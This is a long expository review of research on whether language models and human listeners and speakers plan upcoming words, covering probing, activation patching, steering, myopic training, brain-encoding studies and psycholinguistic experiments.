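In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the same roles, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. The hidden states for the reversed sentence were closer to those for the original, apparently because the two sentences have the same grammar. People instead rated sentences with the same roles as more similar. However, some attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, did register who did what. A probe on the hidden states could therefore miss information about roles that the model has elsewhere.

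*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the story about the grandparents. The researchers tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed by a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each prompt, they checked which of two answers the model preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 92% to 97% without the negation and 45% to 58% with it. The models often answered "bird" for an animal that cannot fly.

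Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs, though often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues then blocked attention in the later layers, so that each position could use only itself and the first token. When the block started at the best layer, scores on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose that layer using the same prompts, which inflates the result a little. They conclude that later layers promote associated words and can override earlier processing that handles the negation correctly.

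They also examined how two of the models process negation. The models suppressed the negated concept to some extent, but mostly built a representation of its opposite, so that "not gas" promoted words such as "solid". Word association and the message can therefore affect the same prediction at different layers, much as both affected where Kukona and colleagues' listeners looked.

All these results come from openly available models well behind the leading models of 2026, for which there appear to be no published role-reversal tests. The leading models would probably do well on such sentences, but a correct answer would not show whether the message or an association had activated the word inside the model.

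### A same-words control for planning

Hanna and Ameisen's prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" has the same weakness as the story about religious grandparents. The features for "accountant" may be active because the model has inferred which job the sentence describes, or because "financial records" often appears near "accountant".

A simple control would add "never" to the prompt, making it "Someone who never handles financial records is". In the earlier example, the probability of "an" was 0.6, and deleting "accountant" would lower it to 0.2. Suppose someone who understood "never" would lower the probability of "accountant" to 0.02 and give all other nouns that take "an" a total of 0.08. The probability of "an" would then be 0.10. If the model relied only on word association, the probability would stay at 0.6.

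| Test at "is" | Association alone | Plan based on the message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "an" after "handles" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "an" after "never handles" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probe for "accountant" | Equally successful after both prompts | Successful mainly after "handles" |
| Removing "accountant" after "handles" | "An" falls to 0.20 | "An" falls to 0.20 |
| Removing "accountant" after "never handles" | "An" falls to 0.20 | "An" falls only from 0.10 to about 0.08 |

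The ordinary prompt gives the same results in both columns, even when researchers intervene. Removing "accountant" shows whether the noun affects the article, but not why the noun was active. Researchers can use the control prompt to test whether the message matters, but they cannot identify a noun from the article alone. Convincing evidence would have to show that the choice of article changes with the message, and that removing the noun affects this choice when the message supports that noun.

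If a probe detected "accountant" after "never handles", the result would be ambiguous. Word association might have activated the noun as a likely continuation, or the model might represent it in order to rule it out, as the suppression that Zhou and colleagues found suggests. Removing the noun's representation would help distinguish these explanations. The probability of "an" should fall under the first and stay the same or rise under the second.

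Real models may well fall between the two columns. If "never" lowered the probability of "an" from 0.6 to 0.4, the model would be sensitive to negation by Zhou and colleagues' measure, even though association might still explain most of the remaining 0.4. Researchers should therefore report both the size and direction of the change in probability. They should also check that the model interprets the prompt correctly, because a model that failed to process "never" could plan "accountant" from the wrong message, and its results would look like association.

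Negation also has the drawback of ruling out one job without pointing to another. Role reversal can do both. "The person whom the firm hired is" suggests "an employee", while "The person who hired the firm is" suggests "a client". The likely noun and its article both change, though the words are almost identical. A model guided only by which words appear, not their order, should choose much the same article in both sentences. Researchers could also copy the hidden state at "is" from one sentence into the other. If the article and noun both changed, the copied state must have carried information about who hired whom, or something the model had derived from it. A fair test would need many such pairs, including some in which the usual order suggests "a" and the reversed order "an".

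No published study of planning in language models appears to have run a same-words control, which changes the message but keeps the words the same. In their main experiments, Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the "accountant" features but did not include this control. Ma and Rui used both probes and activation patching, but a word activated by association could pass both tests.

Hanna and Ameisen's subtraction task comes closest to separating the message from word association. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" should lead to "is 1", and it is harder to see how the separate words could suggest that. But a model may have learned to connect 5 and 4 with 1, just as it connects financial records with accountants. Changing the sentence to "There were 5 dogs and 4 arrived" would keep both numbers but require "are 9".

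## Decoding future words from brain and model activity

In the experiments on "an" and "served", researchers infer what people expected from how they react to a word. A more direct approach is to look for signs of the expected word before it occurs. If the brain activity of someone who has heard "You never forget how to ride a" already carries information about "bicycle", the listener may have predicted it. Researchers probe language models similarly, by checking whether earlier hidden states carry information about later words.

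Both methods rely on a statistical model to find the trace, which creates a new problem. Because words that tend to occur together carry information about one another, the statistical model may connect "bicycle" with "ride" by itself, even if the brain or the language model has not prepared any upcoming word.

### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity from nine people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The listeners were not asked to predict anything. The electrodes touched the brain directly, which gives a clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp.

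The researchers represented each word in the podcast by a vector of 50 numbers from GloVe, a system that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar texts. A regression then learned to estimate the activity at an electrode from the vector of the word being spoken:

activity at time t ≈ weights for time t × vector of the word

Here t is the time relative to the start of the word, and each t has its own regression. The researchers scored each regression by the correlation between its estimates and the real activity, on words left out of the fitting. A correlation above zero at a negative t means a word's vector carries information about brain activity from before the word began.

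The correlation peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began, about two words earlier at the podcast's pace. This early signal was stronger for words GPT-2 had predicted correctly. Goldstein and colleagues took both findings as signs that the brain constantly predicts the next word, as a language model does.

People can predict words when asked. A separate group of 50 volunteers guessed each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

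Because neighbouring words are related, the researchers ran several checks. They removed from each vector the information it shared with the previous word's vector. They also replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, which identify a word but contain no information about its meaning, and left out pairs of words that occurred more than once. The early signal remained after each check.

### The same signs in a sound recording

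Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that the regression could produce both signs even if the listener never thinks ahead. Suppose someone hears "Sherlock Holmes" many times. "Sherlock" causes a certain pattern of brain activity, and a regression given the vector for "Holmes" can learn that this pattern usually comes just before that word. It will then estimate the activity before "Holmes" quite well.

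Let x₀ be the vector of the current word, x₋₁ the vector of the word before it, and y₋₁ the brain's response to that earlier word. If x₀ helps to predict x₋₁, and x₋₁ helps to predict y₋₁, then x₀ will often help to predict y₋₁. This could also explain why predictable words have a stronger early signal. "Holmes" is predictable because "Sherlock" often comes before it, and the regression can use the same link to predict "Sherlock" from "Holmes".

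To test this explanation, Schönmann and colleagues used passive control systems, which contain information about the stimulus but cannot predict what comes next. They first found both signs in the brain activity of three people who had listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. This time the recordings came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They then ran the same analysis on the passive control systems instead of the brain activity.

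One control replaced the activity at each moment with the vector of the word being spoken. The other used the sound of the audiobook, measured as overall loudness and energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs appeared in both controls. The vector for "Holmes" could partly predict the sounds before "Holmes", and predictions of this kind were better for predictable words. A sound recording has no expectations, so neither sign is enough to show that a brain has them. The results were the same for the podcast from the original study.

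A second set of brain recordings, from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech, fits this explanation. The early signal was no stronger for predictable words in either the brain recordings or the audio. But this set contained less than a tenth as much data per person as the first, so noise could also explain the missing effect.

### Why the corrections did not work

Leaving out repeated pairs removes only one kind of dependency. If "window" follows "the", "a", "my" and "that" once each in a story, no pair is repeated. But all four words are short and usually unstressed, so a regression can learn that "window" tends to follow a brief, quiet sound. Schönmann and colleagues found that random vectors could still predict the preceding sounds after they left out the repeated pairs.

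Regressing out the previous word looks more thorough. The researchers predicted each vector from the one before it and kept only the remainder:

r₀ = x₀ − B x₋₁

B holds the regression weights that make the prediction as accurate as possible. The remainder r₀ has no linear relation to x₋₁ and, as expected, could no longer predict the earlier vectors. But it could still predict the earlier sounds, and again did so better for predictable words.

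This is possible because the sound of a word is not a linear function of its vector. The correction removes what the vectors for "Holmes" and "Sherlock" share, but the remainder still identifies the word "Holmes". A regression can use that remainder to relearn that "Holmes" usually follows a particular sequence of sounds, or a particular pattern of brain activity. The dependency is in the language itself, so correcting one representation of the words doesn't remove it from the others.

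### What defenders of the method can reply

The controls show that both signs can arise without prediction. The listeners may still have been predicting, and Schönmann and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

Goldstein and colleagues' best evidence comes from words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's top guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". Brain activity matched GPT-2's guess before such words began, then matched the word people heard. Prediction would produce this pattern, whereas a link between "rainforest" and the words before it cannot explain why the earlier activity matched "ocean".

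However, GPT-2 predicted "ocean" from the preceding words, so its guess may be even more closely tied to them than the speaker's actual word is. The vector for "ocean" could then help a regression estimate brain activity caused by "deep in the". Researchers could check this by using GPT-2's wrong guesses to predict the sound of the podcast. If the guesses predicted the sound as well as they predicted brain activity, they would add no evidence that listeners' brains predict upcoming words.

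Defenders of the prediction account could also use the control as a benchmark. If the brain predicts the next word, its early activity should carry more information about that word than the sound alone does. Schönmann and colleagues did not find this in their recordings, but they think electrodes placed on the brain, which pick up less noise, might detect it.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the early signal resembles the response to the word itself. They analysed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings. The early signal remained even after they removed information about the eight preceding words. They then trained a regression on activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began and tested it on activity from before the word. If listeners activate a word's usual representation in advance, the regression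 should also work on this earlier activity.

It worked only in about the last 400 milliseconds before the word, although the early signal began about a second before it. When the researchers also removed everything in the early activity that correlated with the later activity, this overlap disappeared but most of the early signal remained. They conclude that most of the early signal is not pre-activation.

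The overlap could still reflect real prediction. Removing the later activity would erase the overlap whether or not prediction caused it, so its disappearance is weak evidence of its cause. The brain might also represent an expected word differently from one it has heard. Azizpour and colleagues found that a word's representation keeps changing even after people hear it, which makes it hard to say what a prediction should resemble.

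They also tested whether adding the vector of the next word improves estimates of the response to the current one. It did, but only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when listeners were usually already hearing the next word. Adding the previous word's vector helped immediately. A 2023 study by Caucheteux and colleagues had reported that future words help, but it used brain scans that blur together about eight words at a time. The two critical papers share an author and recordings, so they are not fully independent.

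Azizpour and colleagues describe more controlled experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun indicated whether the noun referred to something living. These experiments left a one-second gap before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess.

In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls the explanation based on dependencies in language the "mirage" pathway and urges researchers to add causal experiments. Researchers can't easily change a listener's expectation of one word without changing anything else, but they can come much closer to this with a language model.

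### Finding later words in a hidden state

A language model computes its hidden states from the text so far. A hidden state therefore cannot contain more information about a later word than that text does:

information(hidden state, later word) ≤ information(text so far, later word)

As Sion points out, a probe can show only that a model has put information already in its input into a form the probe can use. If the text makes the later word easy to guess, the probe itself may be predicting it, like the regression that inferred "Sherlock" from "Holmes".

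*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tried to recover the tokens after the next one from single hidden states of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would write "New York City" there.

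With a prompt trained for this purpose, the model correctly produced the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies. A single hidden state can therefore carry information about more than the next token.

The result is weaker evidence of preparation than it may seem. The researchers had already put "New" into the text when the model had to produce "York", so it did not have to get both words from the hidden state. They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was more than 90% confident of the next token, but 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Copying the state into another run shows that it can influence the output there, but not that GPT-J relied on that information in the original sentence.

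Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) does, and defines planning at a given scale as the ability to decode information about content of that scale before the model generates it. Its probes recovered information about coming paragraphs equivalent to at least five tokens of the future text. But information about the next word can also be decoded from the sound of the Sherlock Holmes audiobook, and a recording does not plan, so decoding alone is not enough to show planning.

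### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, called probes, to predict properties of a model's entire response from its hidden states on the prompt, before the model had written anything. These properties included the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. In another task, the model continued the first sentence of a story with a sentence about a new animal, and the probe had to predict the animal.

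The probes did better than chance on all six tasks and on new collections of prompts, for instance when the researchers trained them on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. Larger models within a family gave better results. When the researchers asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

Dong and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. But the probes may have beaten chance just by picking up what the prompt asks for. A teacher who reads a word problem about mango and coconut trees can estimate how many steps the solution needs, and a question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date.

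The difficulty is greater because the models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt led to exactly one response. Even a model that doesn't plan ahead will then always reach the same animal from the same opening. A probe could learn which openings lead to foxes even if the model hasn't planned to mention a fox when it starts.

The researchers also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, writing more locally, and then returning to the plan. However, they had trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the probes would miss the same information if the model stores it differently while writing. Similarly, a regression trained at 300 milliseconds misses much of what the brain represents at other times.

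Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with the animal stories. They gave several models 1,000 story openings and kept only the stories with the four most common animals, which usually left more than 600. Their probes did well on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Dong and colleagues had also used, and on two Qwen-3 models, scoring about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. On the other models, the probes scored below 0.5.

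Hanna and Ameisen then paired each opening with one that had led to a different animal. They copied all the hidden states at the last token of the second opening into the same position in the first, and let the model write. If those states determined the animal, the story should contain the animal that the second opening had led to. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested this way. In most cases, the original animal did not change.

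Some of the matches may also be accidental. If the swap merely disturbed the model and made it choose one of the other three animals at random, a third of the changed stories would match the second prompt by chance. The animal changed in fewer than 30% of stories, so chance could account for matches in up to 10% of all stories.

The test replaced the hidden states only at the last position, so the model could still use the original opening of the prompt to choose an animal. The result therefore shows that the last position alone does not determine the choice, but the model might hold a plan at another position or spread across several. Llama 3 responded to the swap more often than the Qwen-3 models did.

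Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models plan these sentences at all, because the words before the animal hardly depend on which animal it is. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many other animals could have been small and curious, so the model didn't need to choose the fox until it reached that word.

### Passive controls for language models

A probe of hidden states needs a baseline, like the sound recording used for brain activity. Researchers could train the same probe on a representation of the text that doesn't include the model's plan, then measure how much the hidden states improve its predictions of future words.

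| Comparison | Information it has | What to conclude if the hidden states do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | How common each ending is | The probe may only be guessing common endings |
| Static vectors of the words in the prompt | Which words the prompt contains | Association between words may be enough |
| An untrained copy of the model | The words and their order | The probe may need nothing the model has learned |
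| A different model that reads the same text | What a good reader could infer | The probe may have found a reader's expectation |

Static vectors are the closest equivalent to the GloVe vectors in the brain studies. A word has the same static vector wherever it appears, so the vector cannot contain anything the model computed from the sentence. An untrained copy has the same structure as the model but random weights.

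A second model that only reads the text is not strictly a passive system, because it also predicts words. For this reason, Schönmann and colleagues did not count GPT-2's vectors as a passive control. But the reading model did not write the text, so it cannot hold the writing model's plan. If a probe of the writing model's hidden states predicts the animal better than a probe of the reading model's, the writing model's states contain extra information. That information might be a plan, or only a tendency to write about foxes that the reading model doesn't share. The comparison would be most useful on openings that the two models continue differently.

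The probe and the amount of data should be the same in each case, and the two models should be about equally capable. The same comparisons would be useful for Kim and Lee's forecasts of the word after an article and for probes at the ends of lines of verse. Ma and Rui treated their probes' failure on ordinary text as a negative control. This failure shows that a probe does not find distant words everywhere, but it cannot rule out guessing from context in a poem, where the context gives much more information about the ending.

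Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the instruction "Write a long story", without written reasoning. Another language model then divided the stories into 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. People who checked a sample of 30 stories accepted 92% of the events.

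At the end of each event, probes predicted the types of upcoming events. The researchers compared these probes with predictors trained on vectors that a separate system had computed from the same text. The scores below are for the next event and measure how well each method ranks events with a given label above those without it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Guess from frequency | Better of the two main text-only predictors | Hidden states |
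|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

In every model, the hidden states predicted at least the next four events better than frequency alone did, but they reliably outperformed the text-only predictors only for the next event. Without the text-only predictors, the study would have appeared to show that models look much further ahead.

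Even the advantage for the next event does not prove that the model plans ahead. Training to predict text shapes a model's hidden states, so they may simply describe the story so far more usefully than general-purpose text vectors do. Jung and colleagues also note that a better text-only method might perform as well as the hidden states.

They then tried to change the stories by steering the hidden states towards or away from events between characters. Strong steering raised and lowered the share of these events in OLMo's stories as intended, but made the writing somewhat worse. Steering did not control these events in Gemma's stories, even though Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models. A probe's score for a future event is therefore a poor guide to whether steering along the same direction can change that event.

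In Sion's puzzles, a probe of the model's hidden states did worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In an early test with 293 pairs of puzzles, the probe identified the path the model had not taken with a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for the baseline.

Sion later used matched puzzles that make some controls fail by design. In both versions of a puzzle, the model takes path A and leaves B and C, but B continues in one version and C in the other. A control that receives only the features shared by both versions must give the same answer for both, so it can be right at most half the time. If a probe did better, those shared features could not explain it. The pairs need careful scoring because a probe that guesses B for one version and C for the other, in random order, gets both right half the time, while two independent guesses would both be right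 only a quarter of the time.

### Which parts of training reward preparation

If a probe beats these controls, the model has computed something about the later word in advance. It may have done so because training rewarded that preparation (pre-caching) or because the same computation helped predict the next token (breadcrumbs). Wu and colleagues show that these two causes correspond to different terms in the training signal.

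Let ℓⱼ be the model's error at position j, which is the surprisal of the token that follows it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of these errors. The model uses the same weights θ at every position, but the calculation is easier to follow if each position i has its own copy, θᵢ. The total training signal is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Each term measures how a small change to the computation at position i would affect the error at position j. In "You never forget how to ride a bicycle", "forget" is at position 3 and "a" is at position 7. The term ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ trains the computation at "forget" to predict "how". The term ∂ℓ₇/∂θ₃ trains the same computation to produce anything that later helps the model predict "bicycle". Terms like the second, where j is greater than i, encourage pre-caching.

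Myopic training keeps only the terms where j equals i. At "a", the model can still read the hidden states at "forget", but training treats those states as fixed numbers. An error in predicting "bicycle" can therefore change how the model uses those states, but not how it computes them. Any information in them that helps predict "bicycle" is there because it also helped predict "how", or by accident.

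Wu and colleagues' artificial task shows what happens when preparation is essential. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ

The answer is the current number if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. The answer at position n never depends on sin(10xₙ), but the next ten answers may. Computing ten sines at once would be hard for a small model, so it does better to compute one at each position and add them up later.

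Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's hidden states at position n, where it was useless for the current answer. The probes could not have computed the sine from xₙ, because xₙ has almost no linear relation to sin(10xₙ). A separate passive control was therefore hardly necessary.

The ordinary model prepared values for later positions even when they were rarely needed. With p at 0.01, the chance that a given value is not needed at any of the next ten positions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model still reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

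On ordinary text, myopic training reduced the benefit GPT-2 drew from context by only about 6%. The myopic model was better on the first few tokens of a text, since it devoted no computation to preparing for later tokens, but it soon did worse than the normally trained model.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens. They trained another copy of GPT-2 that read its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model and was optimized at each position only to predict the next token. Its average surprisal was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Small models therefore seem to lose very little accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

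The evidence that the gap widens with size comes from Pythia models, which had already had normal training before the researchers trained them further with the myopic method. The models may have kept some of the preparation they learned in normal training, which would make the gap look smaller. The researchers also cut all the training texts in these experiments to 64 tokens, which is too short for a plan that spans a page.

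Rofin and colleagues' results on children's stories suggest that the amount of preparation also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found lookahead in its path-finding models whether they were trained to predict only the next token or several future tokens at once, so ordinary next-token training can produce lookahead when the task requires it.

Pre-caching is not the same as planning, though. A stored sine is used in a later calculation but carries no information about what the model will write. A plan can also consist of breadcrumbs. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the features for "accountant" help the model choose the next token, "an", so myopic training would reward them. A small effect of myopic training is therefore evidence against preparation that has no immediate use, but not against Hanna and Ameisen's kind of plan, which has to shape the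 words leading up to its goal.

### Why training on existing text may discourage planning

Under teacher forcing, a poor prediction of the article adds little to the model's loss. Suppose the text contains "an accountant" and the model gives "an" a probability of only 0.2. This adds a surprisal of log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, only once, because the model then predicts "accountant" from a sentence that already contains "an".

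Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. They add that planning backwards from a goal is hard to learn. A model may therefore learn to do it only after it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its error.

Training still puts some pressure on a model to anticipate later words. People often know where a sentence is going, so their early words contain clues to the later ones, and a model that works out the likely ending can predict the words in between more accurately. The model can also avoid the 2.3 bits of loss by learning to anticipate nouns that take "an". But this pressure applies one token at a time. Training never exposes the model to the consequences of a poor choice that makes the ending of a paragraph impossible, because the next token always comes from a text whose author avoided that choice.

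Reinforcement learning encourages models to prepare for later words, because an early word that spoils the ending lowers the reward for the whole answer. Today's leading models receive a lot of this training, while the GPT-2 and Pythia models tested had none, so those experiments may underestimate how much current models prepare.

That is still a prediction, with little evidence for it. Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen-3 models before and after their later training and found mixed results. Reinforcement learning also often lets a model reason in writing before it answers. A model that can write down how its answer will end has less need to keep the ending in its hidden states.

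## What experiments on speakers add

Most of the experiments on people so far measured readers or listeners, but a language model writing a story is more like a speaker. Speakers have more to gain from planning than listeners do, because their early words limit what they can say later. A listener who expects "bicycle" and hears "elephant" loses a fraction of a second, but a speaker who has said "You never forget how to ride an" can no longer say "bicycle" next and has to finish the sentence another way.

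Researchers who study speech also disagree about how much people plan and how much they improvise. On the most radical "incremental" account, people start talking as soon as the first word is ready and prepare each later word while they say the one before. On other accounts, speakers need to have at least the verb ready before they can begin.

Experiments on speakers are most comparable to model tasks in which the prompt determines the content, such as answering a question. Speakers in these experiments start with something to say, such as a sum or the contents of a picture, and researchers measure when the words for it become ready. A model continuing an open-ended story has no such message to start from.

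### How long people wait before they speak

If speakers prepare the end of a sentence before they start it, a difficult ending should delay the first word. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) tested this by showing people arithmetic problems such as 21 + 26 and asking them to say the sum. One group of 32 gave the number alone, a second said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". The third group's first three words were the same for every problem, so they could have started at once and worked out the sum while speaking.

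The third group waited as long as the others before speaking, about 2.3 seconds on average for problems without carrying. A harder ones column raised the average wait from 2,159 to 2,433 milliseconds, and a harder tens column raised it from 2,194 to 2,397. The third group seems to have finished the sum before speaking, because they said "the answer is" 30 milliseconds faster when the tens column was harder.

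Speakers in this task had no incentive to start quickly. In a second experiment, 50 people had to begin saying "The answer is" before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out and set off a beep. The average delay before speaking fell from 2,281 to 634 milliseconds for the same problems, with no loss of accuracy. People now did part of the sum while talking, and took 771 milliseconds to say "the answer is" when the ones digits were hard to add, compared with 729 when they were easy. But hard ones digits still delayed the start slightly, from 621 to 647 milliseconds, so even under time pressure people had begun working on the end of the sentence before they started speaking.

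Ferreira and Swets conclude that how far ahead people plan is partly under their control. Starting to speak early was also more efficient, since the total time spent waiting and speaking was about a second shorter than in the first experiment. People apparently prefer to plan more than they have to.

The delay shows that people were working on the sum, but they may not have been preparing the word. Someone can know that the answer is 47 without retrieving "forty-seven", and arithmetic may slow the start just by taking up attention. "The answer is" also fits any sum, so the ending did not shape the words before it. This could therefore be forward planning, but not backward planning, by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

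Ferreira and Swets describe an experiment by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues that is more closely tied to words. For 25, French speakers say the equivalent of "twenty-five", and Dutch speakers say the equivalent of "five and twenty". The French speakers answered 56 milliseconds faster when they saw 21 + 4 than 4 + 21, and the Dutch speakers were 51 milliseconds faster with the opposite order. The difference between the languages disappeared when people typed their answers. People therefore seem to prepare the parts of a number in the order in which they will say them.

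The time a speaker takes to start talking has no direct counterpart within a single pass through a language model, because the model does about the same amount of computation to produce "The" whether the sum is easy or hard. A model that reasons in writing takes longer on harder problems, but then its plan is in the text. The frame "The answer is" could be more useful, because researchers could compare a model's accuracy when it has to give the sum immediately with its accuracy after those three words. An improvement might mean that the model calculates while it writes them, or only that the phrase signals that a number comes next. To find out, researchers could change the hidden states at the word "answer" and see whether the model then gives a different number.

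### Distractor words and the order of planning

In picture-word interference experiments, people describe a picture while ignoring a written or spoken distractor word. They are slower to name a cat if the distractor is "dog" than if it is "chair". Researchers usually attribute this delay to the stage at which a speaker selects a word by its meaning and grammar, before preparing its sound. If a distractor related in meaning to the last word of a sentence delays the first word, the speaker was probably already selecting the last word before starting to speak.

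Meyer (1996), in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, asked Dutch speakers to describe pairs of objects with sentences such as "the arrow is next to the bag". Distractor words related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence. Distractors that sounded like one of the nouns affected when speakers started only if they resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently selected "bag" before they said "the arrow" but had not yet prepared its sound. A speaker's choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, so a test based on that choice might underestimate how far ahead they plan. They could have selected "accountant" much earlier and prepared its first vowel only just in time to say "an".

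Verbs are a good test of longer-range planning because in some languages they come at the end. In *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015) asked 24 Japanese speakers to describe pictures of actions in two words. The descriptions began with either the subject, as in *inu-ga hoeru* ("the dog howls"), or the object, as in *neko-o naderu* (literally "cat pet", or "someone pets the cat"). A distractor word appeared briefly on each picture. Some distractors were related to the verb, such as "rub" for "pet". Each of these also served as an unrelated distractor for another picture, so differences in length or frequency could not explain the results.

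| What people said | Wait with related distractor (ms) | Wait with unrelated distractor (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone, "howl" type | 786 | 760 | 26 |
| Verb alone, "pet" type | 794 | 761 | 33 |
| Noun alone, subjects such as "dog" | 652 | 660 | −8 |
| Noun alone, objects such as "cat" | 642 | 647 | −5 |
| Subject, then verb | 766 | 764 | 2 |
| Object, then verb | 764 | 736 | 28 |

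The distractors slowed people who named only the action but had no reliable effect on people who named only the noun. In two-word sentences, they delayed the start of speech only when the object came first. Momma and colleagues suggest that speakers need the verb before they can say its object but not before they can say its subject, perhaps because verbs are grammatically closer to their objects than to their subjects.

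The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of sentence is weak. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the main analysis (p = 0.054) and missed it by more in a more cautious version (p = 0.14). The spread of starting times differed more clearly (p = 0.02), because the distractors mainly affected the slowest responses.

Speakers may even plan a distant word before a nearer one. In *Beyond linear order*, Momma and Ferreira had 60 English speakers describe pictures with sentences such as "The octopus below the spoon is boiling" or "The octopus below the lemon is swimming". The octopus performs the swimming but undergoes the boiling, as the object of a verb typically does. Distractors related to verbs like "boil" delayed the word "octopus" by 72 milliseconds, but distractors related to verbs like "swim" did not. Momma and Ferreira conclude from six experiments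 that speakers retrieve "boiling" before they say "octopus" and before they retrieve "spoon". However, the speakers had studied the pictures and sentences beforehand, which may have made it easier to look ahead.

If language models plan in a similar way, measuring how probe accuracy falls with each extra token could be misleading. A model might have prepared "boiling", five words ahead, but not "spoon", only three words ahead. Averaging over all the words at a given distance would hide this difference.

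Researchers can also inject a distractor into a model by adding a vector for another word to an early hidden state. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *What's the Plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, each question suggested one of two nouns, such as "heart" or "eye". For each noun, they averaged the hidden states near the end of its questions, then took the difference between the two averages. They scaled up this difference and added it to the hidden state at a single token of a new question, such as the question mark. This changed both the noun in the answer and words leading up to it, such as the article.

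Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan in this sense, but Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always chose "a". One possible reason is that a strong push can create a plan that a small model would not form by itself. The two nouns in each pair also take different articles, so the added vector may push the model directly towards "an" as well as towards "eye".

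Steering of this kind succeeds when the model writes the injected word, whereas speakers are supposed to ignore a distractor. Weaker steering would be closer to the experiments on speakers. In "You never forget how to ride a bicycle", researchers could add a small multiple of the vector for "scooter" or "carrot" at "forget" and measure how the probability of "ride" changes. "Scooter" might compete with "bicycle", as related words seem to do in people, or support it because their vectors are similar.

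The single-word tasks used by Momma and colleagues suggest two controls. The first is to add the same vectors just before the model writes "bicycle", to check that they affect that word at all. The second is to add them in a sentence where "ride" leads to a different ending, such as "ride a wave". If the "scooter" vector changed the probability of "ride" by the same amount there, its effect would not depend on the model planning "bicycle".

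### Words and sounds that come too early

Slips of the tongue can also reveal planning. Someone who means to say "a reading list" might say "a leading list", with the "l" of "list" one word early. Whole words can move too, as when "how to ride a bike" becomes "how to bike a ride". "Bike" had not yet occurred in that sentence, so the speaker must have had it ready before the point where it belonged.

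A single sound error is less convincing, because people could confuse "r" and "l" by chance. Researchers need to show that wrong sounds match upcoming words more often than they would by chance. Slips that repeat an earlier sound, such as "a reading rist", are a useful comparison because they don't require the speaker to look ahead.

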